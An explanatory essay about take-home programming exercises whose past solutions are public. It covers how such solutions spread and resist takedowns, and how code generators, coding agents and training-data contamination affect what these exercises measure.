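# Code generators and take-home programming exercises whose past solutions are public

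## What does a take-home programming exercise measure?

A take-home programming exercise is graded programming work that students do unsupervised, with their own tools and before a deadline. University courses rely heavily on such exercises, and many set the same ones every year, so earlier students' solutions accumulate in public repositories (online folders where programmers store and share code). Since 2021 students have also had code generators, which are tools built on a language model that write code from a description or from partial code. The newest can do a typical exercise from start to finish. Public solutions could make exercises much easier for a model even if keeping those solutions secret would not have protected the exercises. People often conflate these two questions.

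The reasoning behind a mark is roughly that the code works and the student produced it, so the student has the skill. Specialists in educational measurement call this a validity argument. *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* (2025), an essay from the University of New South Wales, traces the idea to Messick and Kane. In the 1990s they treated the result of an assessment as a premise, the meaning people give it as a conclusion, and everything in between as assumptions that need support. Nobody can prove all of those assumptions, and Kane asked only that the argument be highly plausible. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) consider a submission valid if it represents the student's actual capability. They also treat validity as a property of the occasion more than of the task, so the same exercise may be good evidence in a supervised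 room and poor evidence at home.

A teacher can check that the code works by running it, but mostly assumes that the student wrote it. Running the code still shows whether it works when a code generator may have written it, but the teacher no longer has grounds for assuming that the student did. Asking for more supporting material does not restore those grounds because, as *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) points out, a student can now generate the tests, the explanations and the report along with the code.

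### From hand-out to mark

*Evaluation of Systems Programming Exercises through Tailored Static Analysis* (2024) describes a common arrangement. The teacher writes a short description and some scaffold code, which consists of starting files with "TBD" comments marking what students need to complete. Each student receives a repository containing these files and a README with the instructions. Automatic checks run on each submission, and students can fix their programs and resubmit.

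Reversing a list is about as typical as exercises get. When Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, wrote up a July 2026 workshop of some seventy computing educators, they recorded the remark that reversing a linked list is "the canonical exercise". Take a simpler version in Python. The README forbids the language's built-in reversing functions, and the scaffold code reads:

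```python
def reverse_list(items):
    """Return a new list with the elements in reverse order.
    Leave the original list unchanged."""
    # TBD
```

A beginner might walk backwards through the positions in the list and type this:

```python
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, 0, -1):
        result.append(items[i])
    return result
```

A list-reversal loop whose `range` ends at 0 looks right, but it turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2]. Python's `range` stops just before its end value, so the loop never reaches position 0. Replacing the 0 with -1 fixes it. Most of what the exercise teaches comes from finding this out, probably after some minutes of irritation.

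An autograder, a program that runs submitted code against fixed tests and returns a mark, catches the slip immediately. Felienne Hermans, who has taught programming in Dutch universities and in a high school, describes the usual two stages. First a compiler or interpreter has to accept the code. Then the autograder runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, often keeping some tests hidden. Suppose the reversal is tested with a three-element list, a one-element list, an empty list and a check that the original list has not changed. The faulty version above passes the last two tests and fails the others, and the student sees something like "2 out of 4 tests passed".

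The review *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023) found that most autograders mainly check correctness, typically by running tests, and that few assess whether the code is readable or easy to maintain. Autograders are useful because they can handle large courses. *Dodona* (Van Petegem, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) describes an introductory Python course at Ghent University that had 442 students in 2021–22. Students had sixty mandatory exercises with weekly deadlines and could submit as often as they liked, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test. The teachers roughly estimated that giving those exercises the same human feedback as the course's tests and exams would take 72 full-time staff.

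Passing tests is imperfect evidence that code works, because students can write a program that merely lists the expected answers, but teachers have good ways to guard against this. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) presents a tool for Java and Kotlin exercises that starts from the teacher's solution. The tool makes copies of that solution with small errors, such as one comparison sign swapped for another, and tries random inputs until it has exposed every faulty copy. In one short example, it needed 21 inputs to expose nine copies. Running the same inputs on a student's submission then provides good evidence of whether it behaves like the teacher's solution.

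None of this effort shows who wrote the code, and the assumption that students write their own was weak long before code generators. The Ghent teachers set one exercise in a supervised test and reused it the next year as mandatory homework. In the test, all 142 students submitted distinct solutions except two, who confessed to an exchange. Most students behind the 382 homework submissions had worked alone or in groups of two or three, but some submissions formed clusters of four or more near-identical programs. The course allowed collaboration in small groups, so part of the overlap was legitimate, but the exercise was much weaker evidence about any one student as homework than as a supervised test.

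### Why the same exercise comes back

It takes a long time to write an exercise that four hundred people can follow and a machine can mark fairly. Van Petegem and colleagues estimate that a new test or exam assignment takes about ten person-hours: two for the idea, half an hour for a sample solution, four for the description, half an hour for translation into English, one for configuring the automatic tests and two for review by colleagues. If a homework exercise takes as long, replacing all sixty mandatory exercises would take 600 person-hours, nearly half of the 1,290 that went into the whole 2021–22 edition of the course. Selecting and reviewing old exercises took 40 hours. After nine editions the teachers had enough material to start reusing homework from four or more years earlier, and they kept writing new assignments only for tests and exams.

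*Designing programming exercises*, Aalto University's guidance for staff, describes the work that goes into an exercise. Besides instructions and a model solution, the author needs scaffold code, one set of tests to guide students and another to grade them, some deliberately wrong solutions to check the tests, and a colleague willing to do the exercise as a student would. The guide also warns that reusing an exercise for many years in a row tempts students to plagiarise, and it recommends new exercises every year, so people who reuse exercises generally know the risk.

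Marking guides also take a lot of work wherever humans do the grading. One instructor in the workshop that Akbar and colleagues reported replaced the final assignment of a 700-student systems programming course with an open-ended project, and spent an enormous amount of time on grading, mostly coaching teaching assistants through an unfamiliar rubric. Reproducing an exercise's difficulty is even harder, because nobody knows how hard a new exercise is until a cohort has tried it. The Ghent teachers use submission data to check whether their exercises run from easy to hard, and a new exercise has no such data.

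Writing new exercises can take less work. Challen and Nordick report that, with their tool, a single instructor at the University of Illinois wrote most of a bank of 771 questions in three years, about one per working day, in a few hours a week. This is the best case for abandoning reuse, but the tool compares only one class (a self-contained unit of Java code) per question, which suits a list reversal but not a project spread over many files. The instructor's writing of new questions also slowed once the bank was large enough.

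### From finishing a line to doing the assignment

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by showing it an enormous quantity of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that it gets better at predicting which piece of text comes next. The trained model generates text by predicting the next piece, appending it and repeating. Program code is text, so models can learn and generate it in the same way. When GitHub, which hosts many of the world's public repositories, announced its tool Copilot, it explained that the underlying model, OpenAI's Codex, had learned from a data set with a much larger share of public source code than that of the general-purpose GPT-3 (GitHub, 2021).

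A model's training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Solutions that students posted that spring could therefore be in the model by the autumn term, but an exercise that a teacher wrote in August could not. The last months before a cutoff may be thinly covered. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. The cutoff limits only what a model learned in training, so a tool with web search can still fetch a page posted yesterday.

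Copilot began as a completion tool. It worked inside the student's editor and suggested whole lines or entire functions as the student typed. In the introductory example in GitHub's documentation, the user types the header of a function that counts the days between two dates, the whole body appears in grey, and the Tab key accepts it. For the list exercise a student would type `def reverse_list(items):`, or simply open the scaffold code, where that line already stands, and get something like this:

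```python
    result = []
    for item in items:
        result.insert(0, item)
    return result
```

The code passes all four tests, so the function's name was enough of a specification. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, typed little more than names and parameters and got back versions of standard textbook algorithms, as he described in *CS educators*, a half-comic warning published by Computer Architecture Today in 2022. Some of the code was wrong in ways a beginner would miss. Copilot's formula for Fibonacci numbers lacks a final rounding step, so it returns about 0.72 instead of 1 for the first one. Completion tools of that generation did not run the code they wrote, so the student still had to submit it, read the failed tests and fix the errors.

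Chat tools let a student paste in the whole exercise statement, get a complete program with an explanation, and paste back any error message for a correction. The student still has to move text and code between the conversation, the files and the autograder.

A coding agent is a code generator that also reads files, runs programs and tests, and corrects its own work over many steps, so the student no longer has to copy text between the exercise and the generator. GitHub (2025) previewed an agent mode for Copilot early that year, and GitHub's *From pair to peer programmer* describes it as reading the entire workspace, planning, applying changes, running the tests and iterating. Given the list exercise as a folder and a one-line request to complete it, an agent opens the README, finds the ban on built-in reversing functions, and fills the gap in the scaffold file. If its first draft swaps elements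 inside the original list, the test for an unchanged original fails, and the agent reads the failure message, rewrites the function to build a new list and runs the tests again. The student may never have opened the file.

A precise statement, marked gaps, visible tests and instant feedback help beginners, but they also make an exercise easy to delegate, because they give an agent what it needs to check its own work. Delegation also extends beyond simple exercises such as list reversals, as in *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026), a paper on coursework in quantum programming.

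Naboulsi (2026), in *Agentic Education*, describes the change as the human moving from driver to reviewer, and notes that the kinds of tool are converging, since Copilot and its rivals now offer completion, chat and agents in one product. This makes it hard for a teacher to apply a rule that allows completion but bans agents, because the submitted file can look identical whichever the student used.

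### Two separate harms

When a student uses a generated answer, the mark may no longer measure skill, and the student may miss the practice. These harms often occur together, but either can occur alone. A student who could easily write the reversal but has an agent do it loses very little, yet the mark is no longer evidence that the student can write it. A student who delegates an ungraded practice set doesn't affect any mark, but reaches the next topic without having dealt with a loop that stops one step too early.

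Dawson and colleagues also separate learning from marking, and focus on the mark. They doubt that lost learning can explain what is wrong with cheating, since universities do not punish students for part-time jobs or hobbies that also reduce study time. They argue that if a teacher cannot tell whether a student can do the task, giving no credit for it is simply assessment and needs no accusation. This is a sensible way to handle marks, but it does not help the student who skipped the work.

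The grading rule in the Ghent course limits how much copied homework can distort the mark, but it doesn't ensure that students practise. The course has two units, each worth a tenth of the final score, and a supervised exam makes up the rest. Within a unit, the teachers multiply the score on a supervised test by the fraction of mandatory exercises solved correctly. Someone who copies all thirty exercises in a unit and then gets 40 per cent on the test earns four of the ten points, while someone who solves them honestly and gets 80 per cent earns eight. Copied exercises earn nothing without skill on the test, so the mark still reflects what students can do. The rule encourages practice only if students anticipate what the test will demand, and Van Petegem and colleagues report that many believe, until they sit the first test, that understanding a program is the same as being able to write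 one.

Code generators seem to encourage that belief. In the 700-student course with the open-ended project, failure rates on the in-person tests rose. The instructor said students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", and did not attribute the rise to cheating. This is one teacher's reading of one course, with no comparison group. By contrast, *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) reports that students' mastery of the course concepts did not decline in a course that permits generative AI on take-home exercises, then gives closed-book written quizzes in class on the code each student submitted. The quizzes count for more than the exercises. This evidence is also thin, because the sample was small. The students also knew that a quiz was coming, which gave them a reason to read the generated code that they would not have had if only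 the take-home exercises were marked.

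## How do past solutions become public, and can they be withdrawn?

Students themselves publish many past solutions, usually for ordinary reasons such as applying for jobs. Programmers use public repositories as portfolios, and a first-time applicant may have little to show apart from coursework. In a letter that GitHub (2016) published, a former University of Maryland student described putting course code online "for employers to view during their hiring process". The department later wrote that current students were finding the solutions and cheating with them.

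Other solutions probably become public by accident. Teachers often distribute scaffold code as a repository, and a student can start work by forking it, or making a linked copy under their own account. If the copy is public, so is every answer the student adds. Carnegie Mellon University's *BusTub*, a database system that students build on in a course, carries a warning in capitals that students who fork it directly or publish solutions can lose their degree, even after graduation. Public forks exist anyway, with the warning still on them. *ICLF* (2026) describes a way to prevent such accidents by having each student work in a private repository that belongs to the teacher's account, though the student can still copy the files elsewhere.

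Students also upload course documents and look up answers on sites such as Chegg and Course Hero. Problems that many universities share have public collections of solutions. Courses in competitive programming, which trains students on short algorithmic puzzles, often take their problems from online banks such as Kattis, and *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) lists repositories with Kattis solutions.

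Solutions can also become public through a course's own forums and handouts. Natanson, in *As CS50 Expanded, Course Materials Became More Publicly Available*, reported on Harvard's introductory course, which tens of thousands of people have taken in some form and whose problem sets rarely change. Staff ran a public Reddit forum where anyone could post code, and the posts stayed up. On a second forum, open only to people taking or teaching the course, students occasionally posted entire problem sets before staff could hide them. Students can also pass on model answers that a teacher hands out after the deadline.

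### How many copies are there?

The largest count of repositories for a named course comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In February 2025, staff of its data structures course, CS 61B, asked for the removal of about 250 repositories in a notice that GitHub (2025) published. Staff listed only copies they had found and chosen to include, so the real number could well be higher. Georgia Tech staff listed about 140, mostly from one software engineering course, in a notice that GitHub (2022) published. More than twenty of those share a name, which suggests that many are forks of one original.

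Some people who post solutions were probably never enrolled in the course. Berkeley puts its course materials on open websites, and GitHub's *cs61a* page lists 63 public repositories connected with a sister course, including one described as coursework for self-study. Carnegie Mellon opens its database course's autograder to outsiders after its own students' deadlines. A university can't threaten outsiders with discipline as it can its own students.

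### The Illinois takedowns

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign tried to remove public copies of past solutions through copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, protects websites from liability for what users upload if the sites remove infringing material when a copyright owner sends a "takedown notice". Illinois staff sent notices about three large second-year courses. The data structures notice (GitHub, 2014) lists 23 repositories. The computer architecture notice, published the following February (GitHub, 2015), has five entries, and the systems programming notice, published days later (GitHub, 2015), has 29.

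Rob Rutenbar, who chaired the department, told Inside Higher Ed that the notices targeted the scaffold code that instructors had written, not the students' code. But most of the entries ask GitHub to remove an entire repository, which would include the student's own work, because "a large portion" of the uploaded code belonged to the university.

Students disagreed about whether this was fair. Cole Gleason, a senior on the committee that hears academic integrity cases, said that students copied from GitHub "all the time". He understood going after people who posted copyrighted code but disliked using the DMCA "in a censorship context". Emily Tran, who led the university's Women in Computer Science chapter, saw no good reason to upload finished assignments publicly. After criticism from students, the department backed down and said it would continue to let them share work online. Rutenbar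 said that students routinely took code down when an instructor asked them personally, but that the department couldn't contact people who had posted anonymously.

Pierce and Zilles's *Investigating Student Plagiarism Patterns and Correlations to Grades* provides some evidence on how much removing old solutions could have achieved. It examined four data structures assignments at a large public university in the Midwest that had stayed essentially unchanged for six semesters, from 2011 to 2014. Software picked out suspiciously similar submissions, and one of the researchers judged which were probably copied. Old solutions clearly circulated, since 57 per cent of the resulting clusters contained students from more than one semester. The other 43 per cent involved a single semester, and taking down every old repository would have done little about those. Some of the old copies may also have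 passed privately between friends. Cheating did not appear to increase as the assignments aged, which is a little surprising if a growing public stock of answers was the main cause.

Malan, Yu and Lloyd (2020), in *Teaching Academic Honesty in CS50*, likewise report that their cases at Harvard quite often involve code shared only among current students. They compare each submission with known online repositories and with past and present classmates' work, rather than trying to get solutions removed from the web.

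### Who owns a student's code?

Copyright normally belongs to whoever wrote the work. Employers own what their employees write on the job, but students taking a course are not working for the university, so they usually own their code unless they have signed the rights away. Contributors to a 2014 Academia Stack Exchange discussion made this point about the United States, and one added that a solution to a simple task may not be original enough for copyright.

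In the list-reversal exercise, the teacher wrote the README, the function's first line and its short description, and the student wrote the loop. The university can make a copyright complaint about the teacher's part if the student publishes the whole folder, but it has no claim if the student publishes only the loop, which is just as useful to next year's class. The university's position is much stronger for a large project with thousands of lines of scaffold code, because the student's additions may not run without it. In a notice that GitHub (2021) published, a University of Toronto teacher claimed copyright only in "some of the code" in a repository, namely the skeleton that the teaching team had written, and separated it from the work of the student and three teammates.

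Berkeley goes much further and claims that the department owns students' solutions. CS 161's *A Guide to Navigating Take-downs* (2022), written for Berkeley staff, suggests a reply in case GitHub's lawyers object that the student owns the solution. The reply is that the solution is a derivative work (one built on someone else's) and therefore still belongs to the department. The 2025 notice for CS 61B repeats the guide's suggested wording that the department owns "not just the skeleton files but the solutions themselves". That is right for copies of model answers that staff wrote, but it goes too far for students' own answers, since in US law the author of a derivative work owns what he or she added. The department can object to the publication of a file that contains its code, but that doesn't make it the owner of the rest of the file.

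A weak claim can succeed because GitHub doesn't decide who is right. According to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, it does little more than check that a notice meets the law's minimum requirements. The user can file a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. Few students are likely to fight a former university over old homework. Anyone filing a takedown notice swears to it under penalty of perjury, so the Berkeley guide tells staff to get written approval from everyone who wrote or substantially edited the assignment, or at least keep proof that they tried. The guide still considers takedowns less work than replacing the assignments every semester.

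Universities also rely on promises from students. According to its notice in GitHub (2015), UC San Diego distributed code for a compiler project under a licence that allowed only private copies. Georgia Tech's notice relies heavily on the honour code that students accept when they hand in work. A university can discipline a student for breaking an honour code, but the DMCA covers only copyright. The code is also much harder to enforce after the student leaves. In a notice that GitHub (2022) published, a university conceded that it could not penalise the students involved because they had already left.

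### Asking students not to publish

At the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, the computing department's *CIS Policy on Students Making Coursework Solutions Publicly Available* bars students from sharing solutions while an assessment is running and from ever publishing code that staff provided. Otherwise, the department only "requests" that they never make their own solutions available to other students, because staff often reuse exercises from year to year.

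The policy also says that students who publish anyway should use a repository on the department's own server and tell the lecturer. This is sensible, since the lecturer can then find the solution and compare new submissions with it. The advice to attach a licence, such as an open-source one, is harder to reconcile with the request not to publish, because an open-source licence gives everyone permission to copy the code.

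In the best-known case, from 2009, San José State University student Kyle Brady posted his solutions after each deadline, hoping that employers would look at them. His professor, Michael Beeson, argued that this amounted to sharing answers with other students. Inside Higher Ed reported that the university's judicial affairs office found no breach of the academic integrity policy, while the copyright question stayed open. Beeson then added a copyright notice to his assignments. According to Techdirt's *Can You Copyright Homework Titles?* (2009), he apparently claimed copyright only in the assignments, including their names, not in the students' code.

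Horstmann (2009), a colleague of Beeson's, doubted that employers cared, asking in *My Department is Slashdotted*, "When is the last time you hired someone because of their TicTacToe program?" That is persuasive for beginners' exercises, such as reversing a list, but less so for a working database or compiler, which may be the most impressive thing a graduate has written. These larger projects also contain the most scaffold code and take teachers the longest to replace, so students and teachers both have the most at stake in the same repositories.

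Many students could satisfy an employer without publishing anything. The Berkeley notice allows owners of private repositories to invite particular people from outside the university, which would include recruiters, but this doesn't help if recruiters only browse public profiles. CS50 has long steered students towards showing personal projects instead of coursework, its teacher David Malan told GitHub (2017).

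Other departments have become stricter. In 2009 David Farber, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told Inside Higher Ed that no school he knew of would permanently forbid unpaid undergraduates from releasing their coursework. Carnegie Mellon's database course now threatens students who publish their coursework with the loss of their degree. The University at Buffalo's *CSE 462/562* (2025), another database course, requires everyone who ever enrolled, including people who dropped it, to keep project repositories private indefinitely.

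### What a takedown cannot reach

The Maryland student who had posted code for employers deleted the repository as soon as the department complained. About two years later the department wrote again, because students were still finding the solutions in a fork, a full copy that another user had made before the deletion. That user did not reply, so the former student filed a takedown notice. Because the former student owned the code, the notice did not raise the difficulty about scaffold code that a university would have had.

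Under the rules in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, a complainant has to find and name each fork, and GitHub leaves unnamed forks online. Removing a popular solution therefore takes repeated searches. GitHub also publishes the notices, with personal details redacted, so each takedown request becomes a public list of places where solutions were available. This makes any repository that stays online after the request, or returns after a counter notice, easier to find.

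A takedown notice to GitHub has no effect on copies held by other hosts or by archives. A copy of Carnegie Mellon's database project is on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, which a complainant would have to contact separately. Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code, copies public repositories and can keep them after the originals disappear. The Internet Archive does something similar for web pages.

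Datasets for training language models also contain copies of past solutions. One of the largest public ones is The Stack, which the research collaboration BigCode first released in 2022. Developers can check whether it includes their repositories and ask to have them removed. The maintainers then leave the code out of later releases, and the terms of use require users to update to the current version. But the maintainers cannot delete old copies from users' computers, and the scheme depends on each developer knowing about it and applying. A teacher whose exercise appears in two hundred students' repositories has no simple way to opt out for all of them.

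The first releases of The Stack included only code under permissive licences, so they left out most coursework that students had posted without a licence. A student who followed Strathclyde's suggestion and chose a permissive open-source licence would have made their solution eligible for inclusion. The second version, from 2024, also included code with no licence.

Opting out does not affect models already trained on the earlier data. If a university has a solution removed in October, a model with a June training cutoff may already have learned from it. A trained model does not store the solution as a file that someone could delete, and the surest way to remove its influence is to train again without it, which is far too expensive to do for one student's homework. Commercial developers don't publish file-by-file lists of their training data, so a teacher usually cannot tell whether a model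 was trained on a given solution.

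## How does a published solution affect what a model writes?

A solution in a public repository can reach a student in three ways. A model may have memorised it and reproduce it word for word or nearly so. A model may also have been trained on the same problem so often that it solves it more reliably, without repeating anyone's solution. Or a coding agent can search the web and read the repository while it works. The training cutoff limits the first two, but a search can also find solutions published later.

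### Word-for-word copying

A model gets better at predicting a passage each time the passage appears in its training data, and code found in hundreds of files appears hundreds of times. If a student's file starts the same way, the most probable continuation at each step may be the next piece of that passage.

In 2021 GitHub published a study of how often Copilot repeated code from its training data. It covered the 453,780 Python suggestions that nearly 300 employees received up to 7 May 2021 while using the tool in their daily work during an internal trial. A program first looked for text that also occurred in Copilot's training code. It treated every bracket and punctuation mark as a word, ignored spaces and line breaks, and kept only overlaps of at least 60 words, or about six average lines. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60.

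This filter left 473 suggestions, or 185 after near-repeats were removed. The study's author then sorted these by hand and excluded 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that almost any programmer would write the same way. The remaining 41 were true copies, about one in every 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot for Python.

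For teaching, the circumstances in which Copilot copies matter more than how often it does. All 41 copied passages appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly copied near the top of an almost empty file, where it had little context. One copy came almost directly from robotics coursework that was online in several variants.

Students may well have seen more copying than GitHub's staff did. Professional programmers mostly work deep inside files that exist nowhere else, whereas a student starts a well-known exercise from a nearly empty file, and the Berkeley course mentioned earlier had some 250 public copies of its solutions. But the 60-word threshold excludes short exercises. The loop that reverses a list is about 20 words by GitHub's count, or about 50 with the teacher's scaffold code. Copying means little for code that short, because two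 students working independently will write the same loop. GitHub also changed Copilot after the trial to require a minimum amount of existing text before it suggests anything, which would have prevented some of the 41 copies.

### What Copilot's filter catches

The study ended with a plan to tell users when Copilot was quoting. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an early step, an option added that June to block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that matched public code. Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, still using a stretch of about 150 characters. If the user chooses "Block", most Copilot products hide suggestions that match or nearly match. If the user chooses "Allow", the suggestion appears and the user can look up the matching files and any licence GitHub has found for them. GitHub says under one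 per cent of suggestions match.

Agents are an exception. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent does not support the Block setting. It keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log, with a link to the original. A teacher who receives only the finished files will not see that log.

Copilot's filter was designed for licensing concerns and does little for teachers. Students with individual accounts choose the setting themselves. The filter's index leaves out private repositories and other hosting sites, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. The index may also lack code from repositories that disappeared before the last refresh, so once a university has had a solution removed, the filter may have no copy to compare with what an older model reproduces. Even a perfect filter would only make Copilot word the answer differently,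 and the new version would pass the same tests.

### Doing better on familiar problems

Contamination means that the training data contains a test problem, its solution or something very close to either. It can help a model even when the model copies no code. For example, a model trained on two hundred students' solutions to an exercise, all of which handle the empty list, may handle that case correctly in a loop it did not copy.

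The training data of commercial models is secret, so outsiders have to look for this effect indirectly. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the training cutoff as a natural experiment. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. The problems came from two websites that published steadily before and after that date: Codeforces, which runs programming competitions, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. If public solutions help because a model has trained on them, much-discussed problems should have an advantage among those published before the cutoff and none among those published after it.

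In July and September 2023, the researchers collected the public GitHub repositories that mentioned either website and counted how often each problem's name or number occurred in them, to measure how much people discussed the problem. The count only approximates the number of published solutions, because a reading list that names a problem adds as much to it as a complete answer does.

On Codeforces each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of test cases that the program passed. On Project Euler the model had to state the final number directly, without writing or running any code. The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how strongly each factor goes with success while the others stay fixed. In effect it has this form, with separate values of *a*, *b* and *c* before and after the cutoff:

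```
ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(difficulty) + c × ln(mentions)
```

Here *p* is the chance of passing a test case or, on Project Euler, of giving the right number. The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 37 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.59. Raising *e* to the power *c* gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the logarithm of mentions rises by one. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but its fitted constant and difficulty coefficient for Codeforces give believable pass rates only if it takes the natural logarithm of difficulty, so it presumably does the same for mentions.

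| Model and website | Odds ratio before the cutoff | Odds ratio after the cutoff | Effect of 100 times more mentions before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 | odds × 1.2 |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 | no problem solved | odds × 6.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 | 1.014 | odds × 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 | no problem solved | odds × 3.1 |

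A hundredfold increase in mentions raises the natural logarithm by about 4.6, which multiplies the odds of a pass by about 1.2 on Codeforces (1.045 to the power 4.6) and about 6.0 on Project Euler (1.478 to the power 4.6). With base-10 logarithms the factors would be only 1.1 and 2.2. The natural-log factors would raise a 37 per cent pass rate on Codeforces to about 42 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance on Project Euler to about 40 per cent. The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker, since its Project Euler result before the cutoff could be chance and its two Codeforces results are too close to tell apart.

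The effect is smaller on Codeforces than on Project Euler, which makes sense. Hardly anyone can answer a hard Project Euler problem without a program, so a model that states the right number has most likely seen it before. GPT-4 solved none of the 72 problems published after the cutoff, so the lack of association there is automatic and isn't evidence about the effect of mentions. A Codeforces problem requires a working program, which a model can often write by combining familiar techniques. Most take-home exercises resemble Codeforces problems in this respect, so the smaller effect probably applies better to them.

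### Other explanations for the pattern

People may prefer to post about problems that use standard methods, which a model would find easier anyway. The regression adjusts for the website's difficulty rating but not for the method or the problem's age. The main safeguard is the comparison with problems published after the cutoff. If this preference explained the result, the same pattern should appear there too. It did not for GPT-4 on Codeforces, but problems from 2022 and 2023 had had little time to collect mentions, so their counts may measure popularity less well.

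The number of times a problem is mentioned on GitHub explains only a small part of GPT-4's decline on Codeforces. In the final version of the paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, the model's pass rate falls from 37 per cent on problems from before its training cutoff to 16 per cent on later ones. A hundredfold drop in mentions would lower the pass rate only to about 32 per cent. Some of the remaining decline may come from exposure outside GitHub, since Codeforces publishes every competitor's solutions after a contest, and some may come from changes in the problems.

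Roberts and colleagues tested whether the mix of topics and difficulty levels had shifted and found no significant difference. But their test statistics are so close to zero that they probably compared proportions instead of numbers of problems, which would hide almost any shift. In their conference slides, they acknowledge many shifts on Codeforces but argue that their conclusion is still robust because the effect on GPT-4 is so large.

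The published intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the regression treats each test case as a separate trial, but one wrong line can make fifty of them fail at once. The cutoff is also inexact. GPT-4's training data includes a little material from after it, and *Dated Data* (2024) cautions that a model's reported cutoff may not hold equally for every source in its training data.

More recent work questions the before-and-after method. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to reword coding problems on which models had clearly done worse after their training cutoffs. With the reworded problems, the decline largely vanished for the same models. Fill-in-the-blank questions and machine-written questions drawn from the same documents also produced very different patterns over time. A drop after the cutoff therefore suggests contamination but doesn't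 prove it, and the lack of a drop doesn't rule it out.

Roberts and colleagues gave the models only a problem's number and asked for its title. The models were not noticeably better at recalling the titles of problems with more mentions on GitHub. This counts against memorised text as a simple explanation for any effect the mentions had on the models' success at solving the problems.

### Finding the solutions in the training data

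The most reliable way to study contamination is to search the training data, which is possible only when a model's developers have released it. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public collections of training data, The Stack and the older Pile, for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. These are two standard sets of short Python problems, about as hard as early exercises in a first programming course.

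"Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models" compared each solution with every stretch of the training code by counting the single-character edits that separated them. It then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism checker that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. A solution counted as "seen" if it had a perfect score on either measure. The Stack contained solutions to 20.8 per cent of the MBPP problems and 18.9 per cent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 3.6 and 12.2 per cent for the Pile. The Stack's maintainers had already tried to remove both sets of problems by matching text, but that method misses copies with renamed variables or different formatting.

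StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 72 per cent of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions had the closest matches in its training data, and 22 per cent of the tenth with the most distant matches. Problems with common solutions might be easier, so Riddell and colleagues compared StarCoderBase with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile. The Stack contained solutions to 104 of the MBPP problems, and the Pile contained only two of those. StarCoderBase solved 71 per cent of the 104 and 34 per cent of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5 per cent of the 104 and 19.6 per cent of the whole set, so the 104 were not easy in general. Training on the solutions is the most plausible reason for StarCoderBase's advantage. The same check is not possible on HumanEval, because most solutions found in the Pile are also in The Stack.

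A perfect score doesn't always mean that the model saw the exercise. Dolos gave 100 to a function that counts the numbers at or below zero, although the reference solution counted those at or above zero. Another match was in code about graphs, where the shared part was a test for duplicates in a list. This affects how far the findings carry over to coursework, because beginners' exercises consist largely of such common idioms, which would be in the training data even if no student had ever published an answer.

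Second, StarCoderBase sometimes failed on problems whose solutions had ten or more matches in its training data. When asked to add up n, n−2, n−4 and so on, it added up every number below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that understanding the description may be the harder part, and the matching code often came without a description. A student's repository is more useful as training data in this respect because it usually includes the teacher's README and scaffold code with the answer.

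### Contamination in current models

Recent models show the same effect on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. OpenAI helped create it and stopped using it in February 2026. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce, for some of the tasks, either the original human fix or specific wording from the problem statement. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training, because the tests check details that the problem statements leave out. Many autograders also have hidden tests, so a model trained on past solutions may likewise use an output format or handle a special case that the README doesn't specify.

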